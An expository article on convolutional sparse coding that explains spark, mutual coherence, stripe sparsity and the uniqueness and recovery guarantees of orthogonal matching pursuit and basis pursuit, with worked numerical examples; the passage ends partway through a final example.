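# Convolutional sparse coding: when the sparsest code is unique and when it can be recovered

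## Convolutional sparse codes and the classical guarantees

Convolutional sparse coding describes a signal, such as a sound recording or an image, as a sum of a few copies of short patterns placed at various positions. The patterns are called filters, and the code lists which filter occurs where and how strongly. A recording of a drum might need only one filter, the sound of a single stroke, and a code that lists when each stroke fell and how hard it was. This code is sparse, meaning almost all its entries are zero, because at most moments no stroke begins.

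*Working Locally Thinking Globally* (Papyan, Sulam and Elad, 2017), which laid the foundation for most of the theory described here, reports that researchers have used convolutional sparse coding to detect patterns in images, tell instruments apart in music and reconstruct three-dimensional trajectories. *Robust Foreground-Background Separation for Severely-Degraded Videos Using Convolutional Sparse Representation Modeling* (2025) applies the method to damaged video, and *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) uses it as a test workload for a neuromorphic chip, a processor modeled on networks of neurons.

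Any short code will do for compression, but people often want the code to explain how the signal was produced, for example which strokes were made and where. That reading is safe only if no other equally short code produces the same signal, and it is useful only if some algorithm can find the code in reasonable time. A theorem from the early 2000s guarantees both for codes with very few non-zeros. It is much less helpful for convolutional codes than one would hope, as a small example shows.

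### Codes and dictionaries

A signal X is a column vector of N samples. A dictionary D is a matrix whose columns, called atoms, are also signals of N samples. Each atom has unit length, so the squares of its entries add up to one. A code for X is a vector Γ, with one coefficient per atom, that satisfies DΓ = X, which means that X is the sum of the atoms multiplied by their coefficients. The support of the code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients.

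Suppose first that D is a basis, with N independent atoms for N samples. Then every signal has exactly one code. The JPEG image format uses a basis of cosine waves. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that it compresses well because the first several coefficients are often large and the later ones very small. But one basis rarely suits every signal. It takes many sinusoids to represent a click and many clicks to represent a hum, so a signal that contains both has no short code in either basis. The usual remedy is to put both sets of atoms into one dictionary, which then has 2N atoms for N samples.

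When a dictionary D has more than N atoms of length N, codes are not unique. The atoms are linearly dependent, so DV = 0 for some non-zero vector V. If Γ is a code for X, then so is Γ + tV for every number t. When the atoms span the whole space, every signal has infinitely many codes. *Highly sparse representations from dictionaries are unique* (Gribonval and Nielsen, 2003) starts its analysis from this fact.

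We need a rule for choosing among the possible codes. The textbook rule is to take the code with the least energy, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This code is always unique and can be computed with a formula, but it tends to spread the signal thinly over many atoms. Sparse coding instead takes the code with the fewest non-zeros, for which there is no such formula. The direct approach is to try every possible support, but with 1,000 atoms and ten non-zeros there are about 2.6 × 10²³ of them. For dictionaries in general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

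### Building the dictionary from filters

An unconstrained dictionary for long signals is also impractical to store or learn. With 10,000 samples and 500,000 atoms, it has five billion entries. For years the standard approach was to cut the signal into short overlapping patches, code each patch separately and average the results, which ignores that neighbouring patches share samples.

The convolutional model keeps one code for the whole signal and restricts the dictionary. Each atom is one of m filters placed at one position in the signal, so D has N rows and mN columns. Each filter has length n, which is much smaller than N. Fifty filters of length 11 on 10,000 samples give the same 500,000 atoms as before, but only 550 numbers define them. To avoid special cases at the ends, the theory usually treats the signal as circular, so a filter that runs off the right edge continues at the left.

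There are two equal ways to write the signal. One is the matrix form, X = DΓ. The other gives each filter dᵢ its own map zᵢ, a vector of length N that holds the coefficient of that filter at every position, and adds up the convolutions:

X = d₁ ∗ z₁ + d₂ ∗ z₂ + … + dₘ ∗ zₘ.

Convolving a filter with its map places a copy of the filter at each non-zero entry of the map, scaled by that entry, and sums the copies where they overlap. The code Γ contains the entries of the m maps, interleaved so that all the coefficients for one position are adjacent.

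A small example shows that the convolution and matrix forms agree. The signal is circular with ten samples, and the only filter is [1, 2, 1]/√6, which has unit length. The dictionary is then a 10 by 10 matrix, and atom i is the filter centred on sample i. Atoms 3 and 4 have coefficient √6, and all other coefficients are zero. In the convolution form, atom 3 contributes 1, 2, 1 on samples 2 to 4 and atom 4 contributes 1, 2, 1 on samples 3 to 5, so the signal is 1, 3, 3, 1 on samples 2 to 5. The matrix form gives the same result row by row. In the row for sample 3, the entries for atoms 3 and 4 are 2/√6 and 1/√6, and multiplying each by √6 and adding gives 2 + 1 = 3.

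Adding a second filter, the spike [0, 1, 0], gives twenty atoms for ten samples. The signal [1, 2, 1]/√6 centred on sample 3 then has a code with one non-zero, a 1 on the atom of the first filter. It also has a code with three non-zeros, 1/√6, 2/√6 and 1/√6 on three neighbouring spikes. Any mixture of the two in proportions t and 1 − t is also a code. The equal mixture has the least energy of these and uses four atoms, so the least-energy rule does not select the one-atom code.

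### Spark and coherence

For a general dictionary D, the exact condition for the sparsest code to be unique depends on the Spark of D, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Equivalently, the Spark is the smallest number of non-zeros in any non-zero vector that D maps to zero. If a code has fewer than Spark/2 non-zeros, it is the unique sparsest code for its signal.

To prove this, suppose Γ and Γ′ are two different codes for the same signal. Then D(Γ − Γ′) = 0, so their difference has at least Spark(D) non-zeros. The difference cannot have more non-zeros than the two codes have together, so if Γ has fewer than Spark(D)/2, Γ′ must have more than Spark(D)/2.

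In the single-filter example, we can find the Spark by hand. A vector γ that D maps to zero must satisfy γᵢ₋₁ + 2γᵢ + γᵢ₊₁ = 0 at every sample. If we flip the sign of every other coefficient, this condition becomes that consecutive entries always differ by the same amount. A sequence with constant steps that returns to its starting value after ten places must be constant. Undoing the sign flips shows that D maps only multiples of (1, −1, 1, −1, …) to zero, and the non-zero multiples have ten non-zeros. The Spark is therefore 10, and every code with at most four non-zeros is the unique sparsest code for its signal.

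At five non-zeros uniqueness really does fail. A 1 on every odd-numbered atom gives the constant signal with value 2/√6, and so does a 1 on every even-numbered atom. The example also shows that a dictionary need not have more atoms than samples for codes to be ambiguous; dependent atoms suffice. (In a square dictionary like this one some signals then have no code at all, among them any signal that D would need the alternating pattern to build.)

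Hand calculation works here because the dictionary is tiny and very regular. In general, finding the Spark means searching through subsets of atoms, which is at least as hard as the problem it was supposed to help with. Lu's (2026) textbook, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, therefore uses the mutual coherence μ, which is easier to compute, as researchers have since the early 2000s. The mutual coherence is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, where the inner product multiplies two atoms sample by sample and sums the results. It is 0 when all atoms are perpendicular and 1 when two atoms coincide up to sign. Computing it takes one pass over the pairs of atoms.

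The Spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the coherence. Suppose D maps a vector with s non-zeros to zero, and let d be the atom with the largest coefficient, of size c. The terms cancel, so the inner product of d with the sum of the other s − 1 terms must have size c. Each of those terms contributes at most μc, so (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, and therefore s ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

### The classical theorem

Put the two facts together and the result is a condition that anyone can check:

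If a code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros, it is the unique sparsest code of its signal, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit find it.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and basis pursuit (BP) are pursuits, algorithms that look for a sparse code given the signal and the dictionary. OMP repeatedly adds the atom that best matches what remains of the signal, refitting all the coefficients after each addition. BP finds the code of the signal with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, a convex problem that standard software solves. In the dictionary with the added spike, this sum is 1 for the one-atom code and 4/√6, about 1.63, for the three-spike code, so BP selects the one-atom code over the three-spike code.

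David Donoho and Xiaoming Huo proved a version of the theorem for BP in 2001, for dictionaries that join two orthonormal bases. Donoho and Michael Elad, and independently Gribonval and Nielsen, extended it to arbitrary dictionaries in 2003. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) then proved that the same condition guarantees success for both OMP and BP. This is surprising, since the two algorithms have little in common and often behave differently in practice.

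The condition also serves as a certificate. If any algorithm returns a code for the signal with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros, that code is known to be the sparsest without a search over astronomically many supports. The answer depends little on the measure of sparsity. Gribonval and Nielsen showed that once BP is guaranteed to recover every code of a given size, each of those codes is the unique sparsest by a family of other measures, including the number of non-zeros.

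The bound cannot be raised if it is to depend on coherence alone. Tropp gives a general counterexample, whose smallest instance is three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to each other. Every pair has an inner product of size ½, so μ = ½ and the bound is 1.5. The three vectors sum to zero, so the sum of any two is minus the third. That sum therefore has a code with two atoms and another with only one.

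The theorem applies only to signals that have an exact sparse code, and almost no signals do. Tropp notes that the signals with an exact code of fewer than N non-zeros form a set of measure zero, so a signal drawn at random has no such code. The theorem assumes that a sparse code generated the signal. It guarantees that the pursuits return this true code, but it does not show that such a code exists.

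Coherence is also a crude substitute for the Spark. When a dictionary has many more atoms than samples, the atoms cannot all be nearly perpendicular, and μ cannot fall much below 1/√N. With N = 10,000, the coherence bound therefore covers codes with at most about fifty non-zeros. But a dictionary of random numbers has a Spark of N + 1, so every code with up to 5,000 non-zeros is the unique sparsest code for its signal.

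Even so, the bound is still used, and not only for ordinary signals. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, rearrange it as μ < 1/(2K − 1), where K is the number of non-zeros, and use it to test whether features extracted from language models remain distinguishable from one another.

### One non-zero in the whole signal

Return to the single filter [1, 2, 1]/√6 on ten samples. Shift the filter by one position and take the inner product with the original: (2·1 + 1·2)/6 = 2/3. Shift it by two positions and only the end points meet, which gives 1/6. At a shift of three or more the copies share no samples and the inner product is 0. The coherence is the largest of these values, μ = 2/3, and the classical bound is

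½(1 + 3/2) = 1.25.

So the theorem covers codes with one non-zero in the entire signal. Bruckstein and colleagues state it for dictionaries with more atoms than samples, but their proofs use only the inner products, so it applies here too. We already know that codes with up to four non-zeros are unique, because the Spark is 10. The coherence bound gives only a Spark of at least 2.5, which means at least 3 because the Spark is an integer.

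If the circular signal has eleven samples, the alternating pattern no longer fits, because two neighbours would have to share a sign. The matrix D becomes invertible, and every signal has exactly one code, sparse or not. The inner products have not changed, so the coherence bound is still 1.25.

Two copies of the filter placed at samples 3 and 8 of the original ten share no samples and are easy to tell apart in the signal. The classical theorem still gives no guarantee, because two exceeds its bound of 1.25. The bound is the same for a signal of a million samples, so it allows only one copy of the filter even when a thousand copies would fit far apart from one another.

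A badly chosen filter is only partly to blame. With one filter the coherence can be as low as zero, as Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2016) point out in the preprint of *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, and a filter consisting of a single spike achieves this. With many filters it can't be zero, because atoms supported on only n samples have little room to be perpendicular. When the number of filters m is large, the coherence is at least about 1/√(2n), however long the signal is. For filters of length 128 that is 1/16, and the classical theorem then covers at most eight non-zeros. Eight drum strokes might be enough for a second of sound, but the limit is still eight for an hour of it.

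The theorem depends on the number of non-zeros over the whole signal, but two atoms can interfere with each other only where they overlap. Papyan and colleagues instead count the non-zeros in the most crowded neighbourhood of the code. They then return to the classical questions of whether the sparsest code is still unique when a long signal contains thousands of non-zeros, whether OMP or BP can find it, and whether any of these guarantees hold when there is noise and the data no longer equal DΓ exactly.

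## When the sparsest code is unique

The classical theorem covers codes with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros, so its reach depends on how small the coherence μ can be. With m filters of length n, the coherence of a convolutional dictionary cannot fall below a certain floor:

μ ≥ √((m − 1) / (m(2n − 1) − 1)).

The formula does not depend on the signal length N. L. R. Welch published limits of this kind in 1974 for multichannel communications, where each transmitted sequence should resemble the others as little as possible, and his formula is still the standard reference in that field. In *Generalized Tan-Arlery-Rabaste-Lehmann-Ovarlez Lower Bound…*, Das (2026) derives a broader limit for radar and wireless signals, which reduces to Welch's formula when there is no Doppler shift (the change in frequency that motion causes).

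### Why the total is the wrong thing to count

The floor follows from a short argument about any M unit vectors in d dimensions. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) extends it to a family of such limits. The Gram matrix is the square table of inner products of all pairs of vectors. Its diagonal entries are 1 because each vector has unit length. An eigenvalue of a matrix G is a number λ for which Gv = λv for some non-zero vector v. The Gram matrix has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to M, the sum of the diagonal. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d eigenvalues equal M/d, so it is at least M²/d.

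The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtract the M ones on the diagonal, and the remaining M(M − 1) squares add up to at least M²/d − M. The largest of them is at least as large as their average, which gives

μ² ≥ (M/d − 1) / (M − 1).

For a signal of N samples, with d = N and M = mN, this limit shrinks towards zero as N grows. A shorter signal gives a stronger result. On a circle of 2n − 1 samples, two copies of filters of length n can overlap on one side only, so each pair of atoms has the same inner product as in a longer signal, and the coherence is the same. Setting d = 2n − 1 and M = m(2n − 1) gives the floor at the start of this section.

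For two filters of length 64, the mutual coherence is at least 0.063. Elad (2018) calculates in *A Tale of Signal Modeling Evolution* that the classical theorem's guarantee then covers only about eight non-zeros in the entire signal, even if the filters are ideal. In general, the limit is roughly √n non-zeros for two ideal filters of length n and roughly √(n/2) for a large set of filters. With two filters, a guarantee for a hundred non-zeros would require filters about 10,000 samples long.

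Coherence is only a substitute for the Spark. With one filter, the exact condition based on the Spark sometimes guarantees uniqueness for codes with more non-zeros. For the filter [1, 2, 1]/√6 on a circular signal of even length N, the Spark is N. With two or more filters, however, the Spark is at most 2n for any signal length, because convolution does not depend on the order of its two inputs. If we place copies of the first filter at n consecutive positions, with the entries of the second filter as their coefficients, we get the same signal as when we exchange the roles of the two filters. These two codes use different atoms and have at most n non-zeros each, so their difference is a vector with at most 2n non-zeros that D maps to zero.

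Two filters of length 64 therefore have a Spark of at most 128, however long the signal is, so no theorem based only on the total number of non-zeros can guarantee uniqueness for every code with 64 of them. But the ambiguous codes in this argument pack all their non-zeros into 64 consecutive positions, which makes that part of the signal complicated. Sixty-four filter copies spread over a long signal without overlapping are a much easier case, because every part of the signal stays simple. Papyan and colleagues start from this contrast.

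### Counting by stripes

To count locally, we take a patch of n consecutive samples and find the atoms that can affect it. An atom also has length n, so it overlaps the patch if it starts at the same sample or up to n − 1 samples before or after. That gives 2n − 1 positions with m filters at each, and the (2n − 1)m coefficients of these atoms form the patch's stripe. Each of the N patches has its own stripe, and neighbouring stripes overlap heavily.

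The stripe sparsity of a code is the number of non-zeros in its fullest stripe. Papyan and colleagues write it ‖Γ‖₀,∞ and call it a pseudo-norm because multiplying a code by 5 leaves the count unchanged, whereas a true norm would grow fivefold. Their problem is to find the code with the smallest stripe sparsity among all codes with DΓ = X.

For the filter [1, 2, 1]/√6, atoms 1 to 5 overlap the patch of samples 2 to 4, so a stripe consists of five consecutive coefficients. The code with non-zeros at atoms 3 and 4 has stripe sparsity 2. Moving the second non-zero to atom 8 lowers the stripe sparsity to 1, because no five consecutive positions on a circle of ten contain both 3 and 8.

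Each patch is a combination of the atoms in its stripe, truncated at the edges of the patch. Since the dictionary consists of shifted copies, these truncated atoms are the same for every patch. Low stripe sparsity therefore means that every patch has a sparse code in one common local dictionary, as the older patch-by-patch methods assumed.

If no stripe holds more than k non-zeros, the whole code has at most kN/(2n − 1). Each non-zero lies in 2n − 1 of the N stripes, so adding up the non-zeros in every stripe counts each one 2n − 1 times, and the sum is at most kN. The limit on the total grows in proportion to the signal's length.

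*A Greedy Approach to $\ell_{0,\infty}$ Based Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Plaut and Giryes, 2018) gives another reason to prefer a local count: a limit on the total lets the atoms collect in some areas of an image and leave others almost empty. Once its algorithm has chosen one atom, it can add many more without raising the local count, as long as they do not overlap. Stripe sparsity differs from the largest number of atoms that cover any one pixel, though the paper treats them as equivalent. For example, if every odd-numbered atom of the [1, 2, 1] dictionary has a non-zero coefficient, at most two of these atoms cover any one sample, yet a stripe can hold three. The paper's upper limit on the total, N/n times the count, applies to atoms per pixel; for stripes the factor is N/(2n − 1).

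### The proof

The proof follows the classical one, with stripe sparsity in place of the total number of non-zeros. It needs a triangle inequality, which says that the stripe sparsity of Γ − Γ′ is at most the stripe sparsity of Γ plus that of Γ′. This holds because, in any stripe, the difference can be non-zero only where at least one of the two codes is non-zero. Its count of non-zeros in that stripe is therefore at most the sum of theirs, and each of their counts is at most that code's stripe sparsity.

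The Stripe-Spark, σ∞, is the smallest stripe sparsity of any non-zero vector that D maps to zero. Suppose that Γ and Γ′ are two different codes for one signal. D maps their difference to zero, so the difference has stripe sparsity at least σ∞, and the triangle inequality gives

‖Γ‖₀,∞ + ‖Γ′‖₀,∞ ≥ σ∞.

If Γ has stripe sparsity below σ∞/2, then Γ′ must have more than σ∞/2. No other code can match Γ.

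In general, computing the Stripe-Spark is as intractable as computing the Spark, so Papyan and colleagues bound it from below with the coherence. Take any set of atoms with stripe sparsity k and form its Gram matrix G. For a vector Δ supported on these atoms, the energy (sum of squared samples) of the signal DΔ equals ΔᵀGΔ. This is at least the smallest eigenvalue of G times the energy of Δ, and at most the largest eigenvalue times that energy. If every eigenvalue is positive, DΔ is zero only when Δ is zero.

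By Gershgorin's theorem, each eigenvalue of G differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. To see why, suppose Gv = λv and vⱼ is the largest entry of v in absolute value. Row j reads (λ − Gⱼⱼ)vⱼ = Σ Gⱼᵢvᵢ, summed over i ≠ j. Dividing by vⱼ leaves factors vᵢ/vⱼ of size at most 1, so |λ − Gⱼⱼ| ≤ Σ |Gⱼᵢ|. Every diagonal entry here is 1, so we only need to know how large this sum can be.

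Consider the row that belongs to an atom d. An atom that shares no sample with d has an inner product of exactly zero with it, so it adds nothing to the row, and a thousand such atoms add nothing either. Atoms that do share a sample with d start at most n − 1 positions before or after it. Those are the 2n − 1 positions of one stripe, the one for the patch on which d sits. This stripe contains at most k atoms of the set, and d is one of them. The row therefore has at most k − 1 non-zero entries off the diagonal, each of size at most μ, and every eigenvalue λ of G satisfies

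1 − (k − 1)μ ≤ λ ≤ 1 + (k − 1)μ.

In the classical version of this bound, k is the number of atoms in the whole set, and the bound makes no use of the zeros in each row. The stripe spans 2n − 1 positions rather than n because counting only the atoms that cover a single sample would miss some of the atoms that overlap d at its other end.

Now let Δ be a non-zero vector that D maps to zero, with stripe sparsity k. The Gram matrix of its atoms has an eigenvalue equal to zero, so 1 − (k − 1)μ ≤ 0, and hence k ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The Stripe-Spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and we arrive at the theorem of Papyan and colleagues:

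If a code has stripe sparsity below ½(1 + 1/μ), every other code for the same signal has a larger stripe sparsity.

For the [1, 2, 1] filter, the eigenvalue bounds are exact for two neighbouring atoms but loose for three. Two neighbouring atoms have inner product 2/3, so their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1/3 and 5/3, which equal the bounds for k = 2 and μ = 2/3. For three neighbouring atoms the bounds are −1/3 and 7/3, so the lower bound no longer rules out a zero eigenvalue. The actual eigenvalues are about 0.14, 0.83 and 2.03, so the three atoms are independent. The bounds are loose because they assume the largest inner product, 2/3, for every pair, while the two outer atoms have an inner product of only 1/6.

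The bound ½(1 + 1/μ) and the coherence μ are the same as in the classical theorem, but the bound now applies to the number of non-zeros in each stripe instead of the whole code. Every code that passes the classical test also passes the new one, since no stripe can hold more non-zeros than the whole code. One can run the test by sliding a window along the code and counting the non-zeros inside it.

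*Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) applies the uniqueness result to models with several layers of codes. *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) studies uniqueness for layered dictionaries that need not be convolutional.

### What is unique

The inequality in the proof establishes uniqueness and also gives a minimum number of non-zeros that any other code for the same signal must have in its fullest stripe. For their recovery experiments on signals of 640 samples, Papyan and colleagues built a dictionary with two filters of length 64 and used a numerical method to reduce its coherence to 0.09. The Stripe-Spark is then at least 1 + 1/0.09, about 12.1, and since it is a whole number it is at least 13. If a code has six non-zeros in its fullest stripe, every other code for the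 same signal has at least seven, and if it has three, every other code has at least ten.

For this dictionary both theorems have the threshold ½(1 + 1/0.09) ≈ 6.06, but what they permit is very different:

| Signal length | Classical theorem, non-zeros in all | Stripe theorem, non-zeros in all |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 6 | about 30 |
| 64,000 | 6 | about 3,000 |

The last column assumes that the non-zeros are spread evenly, with at most six in any stripe of 127 positions. A signal of 640 samples can then have 30 non-zeros, spaced 21 or 22 positions apart. Seven non-zeros within one stripe break the condition, even if there are no others.

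Thirty non-zeros among 1,280 coefficients is still very sparse, and the true limit for this dictionary may be considerably higher. The exchange of two filters described earlier fits inside one stripe, so the Stripe-Spark is at most 128. It is at least 13, so the largest number of non-zeros per stripe that guarantees uniqueness is between 6 and 63. Coherence cannot narrow this range further.

In the theorem, the sparsest code is the one whose fullest stripe has the fewest non-zeros, which can differ from the code with the fewest non-zeros in total. A dictionary with the three filters [1, 0, −1], [1, 1, 2] and [2, 1, 1] shows the difference (the filters are left unscaled to keep the numbers whole). When ten copies of [1, 0, −1] are placed two samples apart, neighbouring copies cancel where they meet, and the sum is 1 at one sample, −1 twenty samples later and zero everywhere else. This code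 has ten non-zeros, at most three of them in any stripe.

The other two filters can produce a single spike from four atoms at two neighbouring positions. The coefficients are −2 for [1, 1, 2] and 5 for [2, 1, 1] at the first position, then 1 for [1, 1, 2] and −2 for [2, 1, 1] at the next. Over the four samples they cover, these atoms sum to 8, 0, 0, 0. Two such groups, suitably scaled, give the same signal as the ten copies. This second code has eight non-zeros, four of them in one stripe, so it has fewer non-zeros in total than the first code but more in a single stripe.

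Neither code is sparse enough for the theorem. The six atoms at any two neighbouring positions cover only four samples, so any five of them are linearly dependent and the Stripe-Spark is at most 5. When a code does meet the condition, the proof shows that every other code for the same signal has a stripe with more non-zeros than any stripe of the first, but it does not exclude a rival with fewer non-zeros overall. If the code's total number of non-zeros is also below half the ordinary Spark, the classical argument rules out such a rival.

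A rival code's fuller stripe also does not have to be in the same place as the original code's fullest stripe. If the two codes agree over most of a long recording and differ only in one short passage, the rival's fuller stripe lies in that passage.

### The constant signal

For the filter [1, 2, 1]/√6 on ten samples, the only non-zero vectors that D maps to zero are, as before, multiples of the alternating vector (1, −1, 1, −1, …), which fill every stripe of five coefficients. The Stripe-Spark is therefore exactly 5, and every code with at most two non-zeros per stripe is unique in the sense of the theorem.

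The coherence bound is weaker because its threshold is still 1.25, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most one non-zero per stripe. This covers the copies at samples 3 and 8, which the classical theorem does not. On a signal of a million samples, it allows 200,000 copies placed five positions apart, while the classical theorem allows only one. The exact Stripe-Spark, which is still 5, allows 400,000.

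Two nonzeros per stripe is the true limit for this filter, as the constant signal with value 2/√6 shows. A 1 on every odd-numbered atom produces this signal, and so does a 1 on every even-numbered atom. In either code, each sample receives 2/√6 from an atom centred on it or 1/√6 from each of the two atoms beside it.

Both codes have five non-zeros and stripe sparsity 3, since a stripe of five consecutive positions contains three odd positions if it starts at an odd one and three even positions if it starts at an even one. Their difference is the alternating vector, as it must be. Their stripe sparsities add to 6, one more than the Stripe-Spark, because their fullest stripes are in different places.

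Every code for this signal has some value a on all the odd-numbered atoms and 1 − a on all the even-numbered ones. Unless a is 0 or 1, all ten coefficients are non-zero, so the signal has exactly two sparsest codes, whichever way one counts. If ten samples of a recording came from five copies of this pattern at the odd positions, no algorithm could tell from the recording alone that the copies were not at the even positions.

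The ambiguity depends on the whole circle. If we remove one copy from the odd code, four non-zeros remain. This is less than half the Spark of 10, so no other code for the same signal has as few non-zeros. The stripe theorem does not apply, because one stripe still contains three non-zeros, but this is still the only code for its signal with at most three in every stripe. Any other code adds a multiple of the alternating vector, which can cancel at most the four existing non-zeros and fills the other six positions, namely the five even ones and that of the missing copy. The missing copy's position and its two even neighbours are therefore all filled. A stripe that begins with these three positions also includes the next even one, so it has at least four non-zeros.

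The same thing happens with other filters. Felzenszwalb (2024), in *Deconvolution with a Box*, studies cameras that shift a coarse sensor in small steps, so each reading is the sum of k neighbouring values of a finer image. This is a convolution with a filter of k equal entries. When k divides the signal length N, a code with ones at every k-th position, and so N/k non-zeros, gives the same constant signal as its copy shifted by one. Felzenszwalb proves that this cannot happen with fewer non-zeros, because any code with fewer than N/k non-zeros has a smaller sum of absolute coefficients than every other code for the same signal, however its non-zeros are arranged.

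For this filter, counting the total number of non-zeros gives a better guarantee than counting them per stripe. Take k = 3 and N = 30. D maps the repeating vector (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …) to zero, and no stripe of five positions contains more than four of its non-zeros. The Stripe-Spark is 4, so the stripe theorem covers only vectors with at most one non-zero per stripe, and therefore at most six in total. Felzenszwalb's result covers any vector with at most nine. With a single filter, the non-zeros of a vector that D maps to zero must extend around the whole circle, so their number grows with the length of the signal. A second filter allows short vectors that D maps to zero, which removes the advantage of counting the total.

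## When greedy and convex pursuit find the code

When a code has few enough non-zeros in every stripe, no other code for the same signal is as sparse, but knowing this does not produce the code. In practice people run a pursuit and hope that it returns the right answer. Papyan and colleagues proved when the two best-known pursuits, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and basis pursuit (BP), do so:

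If a signal has a code with stripe sparsity below ½(1 + 1/μ), then OMP and BP both recover that code.

This threshold also guarantees uniqueness, and it does not depend on the length of the signal. The theorem applies to the ordinary versions of OMP and BP, which do not compute a stripe count; only the proofs use stripes.

### The two algorithms

OMP builds the support one atom at a time. It starts with an empty support and a residual equal to the signal, and then repeats four steps:

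1. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom.
2. Add the atom with the largest absolute inner product to the support.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms in the support by least squares, so that the energy of what remains of the signal is as small as possible.
4. Subtract the fitted signal from X to get the new residual, and stop if it is zero.

Suppose a signal on a circle of ten samples is the sum of two copies of the filter [1, 2, 1]/√6, at positions 3 and 8, both with coefficient 1. The signal's inner product with the shifted filter is 1 at those two positions and at most 2/3 elsewhere. OMP picks one of the two, say position 3, and the refit gives it the coefficient 1. The residual is then the copy at position 8, which OMP picks next, leaving a residual of zero.

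The refit in the third step distinguishes OMP from plain matching pursuit, an older algorithm that subtracts each new atom and leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged. Elvira, Gribonval and colleagues (2019) note in *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* that matching pursuit can select the same atom many times.

BP considers all the codes with DΓ = X at once, instead of making a sequence of choices, and takes the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Writing each coefficient as a positive part minus a negative part, Γ = P − Q with no entry of P or Q below zero, turns this into a linear program that minimises the sum of all the entries of P and Q subject to D(P − Q) = X. General-purpose solvers handle this program well at moderate size. It has 2mN unknowns, which is 2,560 for two filters on 640 samples but hundreds of millions for an hour of recorded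 sound.

### Why OMP stays inside the support

Suppose the true code has stripe sparsity k. Let c be the absolute value of its largest coefficient, and let d be the atom with that coefficient.

The inner product of d with the signal contains a term of size c from d itself, plus one term for every other atom of the support that shares samples with d. Those atoms all lie in the stripe centred on d, so there are at most k − 1 of them, and each contributes at most μc. Even if they all pull in the opposite direction, the inner product still has size at least

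c − (k − 1)μc.

The stripe centred on an atom outside the support contains at most k atoms of the support. Each contributes at most μc to the outside atom's inner product, which therefore has size at most kμc. The inner product of d is larger in size than that of every atom outside the support if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the same as k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

OMP might not pick d itself, since another atom in the support may have a larger inner product with the residual, but it cannot pick an atom outside the support.

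After the refit, the residual is still a combination of atoms from the true support, with different coefficients, so its stripe sparsity is at most k. The same comparison applies to the next step, with the largest coefficient of the residual in place of c. Least squares also makes the residual perpendicular to every atom already chosen, so OMP never picks an atom twice. OMP therefore finds the whole support after as many steps as the true code has non-zeros. The atoms of the support are linearly independent by the eigenvalue bound in the uniqueness proof, so the last refit returns exactly the true coefficients.

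The proof compares the inner products of wrong atoms with that of the atom whose coefficient is largest anywhere in the signal. The atom for a faint drum stroke in a loud recording may therefore have a smaller inner product than many wrong atoms near the loud strokes without causing OMP to fail. OMP selects the loud strokes first, and they no longer interfere by the time the faint one is the largest that remains.

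### Why BP prefers the true code

The mass of a set of coefficients is the sum of their absolute values. Let Γ be the true code, with stripe sparsity k, and suppose a different code Γ′ for the same signal has no more mass than Γ. Then Δ = Γ′ − Γ is non-zero and DΔ = 0.

The code Γ′ equals Γ + Δ. Outside the support of Γ the coefficients were zero, so Δ's entries there add their full ℓ1 norm. On the support, Δ can at best cancel existing coefficients, which reduces the norm by at most the ℓ1 norm of Δ's entries there. So if the ℓ1 norm of Γ′ is no larger than that of Γ, at least half of Δ's ℓ1 norm must lie on the support of Γ. The rest of the proof shows that this cannot happen.

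Since DΔ = 0, the inner product of any atom dᵢ with DΔ is zero as well. The term from dᵢ itself is Δᵢ, so the other terms must add up to −Δᵢ. Only atoms in the stripe centred on dᵢ contribute, each with a factor of at most μ. Writing sᵢ for the mass of Δ in that stripe, we get

|Δᵢ| ≤ μ(sᵢ − |Δᵢ|), and so |Δᵢ| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) · sᵢ.

The i-th coefficient of Δ has magnitude at most μ/(1 + μ) times sᵢ, the mass around it. Summing over the support of Γ shows that the mass of Δ there is at most μ/(1 + μ) times the sum of the sᵢ.

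That sum involves many overlapping stripes, and the trick is to add it up in the other order. Imagine a table with one row for each atom i of the support and one column for each coefficient j, with |Δⱼ| written in row i whenever j lies in the stripe around i. Adding the rows gives the sum of the sᵢ. Adding the columns instead, |Δⱼ| appears once for every atom of the support in the stripe around j, which is at most k times. The whole table therefore adds up to at most k times the total mass of Δ, and the share of the mass on the support is at most

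kμ/(1 + μ).

This is below one half exactly when k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Under that condition, it contradicts the requirement that at least half the mass lie there, so the true code has a strictly smaller sum of absolute values than every other code, and BP returns it.

Both proofs follow the classical ones closely, except that they ignore pairs of atoms that do not overlap.

### Two copies, two positions apart

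For the filter [1, 2, 1]/√6, the coherence is 2/3 and the threshold is 1.25, so the theorem covers at most one non-zero per stripe. With two non-zeros in a stripe, the smallest case the theorem leaves out, greedy and convex pursuit can give different results.

Put one copy at position 0 (which is also position 10 on the circle) and one at position 2, each with coefficient 1. Apart from the factor 1/√6, the signal is 1, 2, 2, 2, 1. Two copies of the filter have inner product 2/3 at distance one and 1/6 at distance two. The inner products with the signal are therefore

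- 1 + 1/6 = 7/6 at positions 0 and 2,
- 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 at position 1,
- 2/3 at positions 3 and 9.

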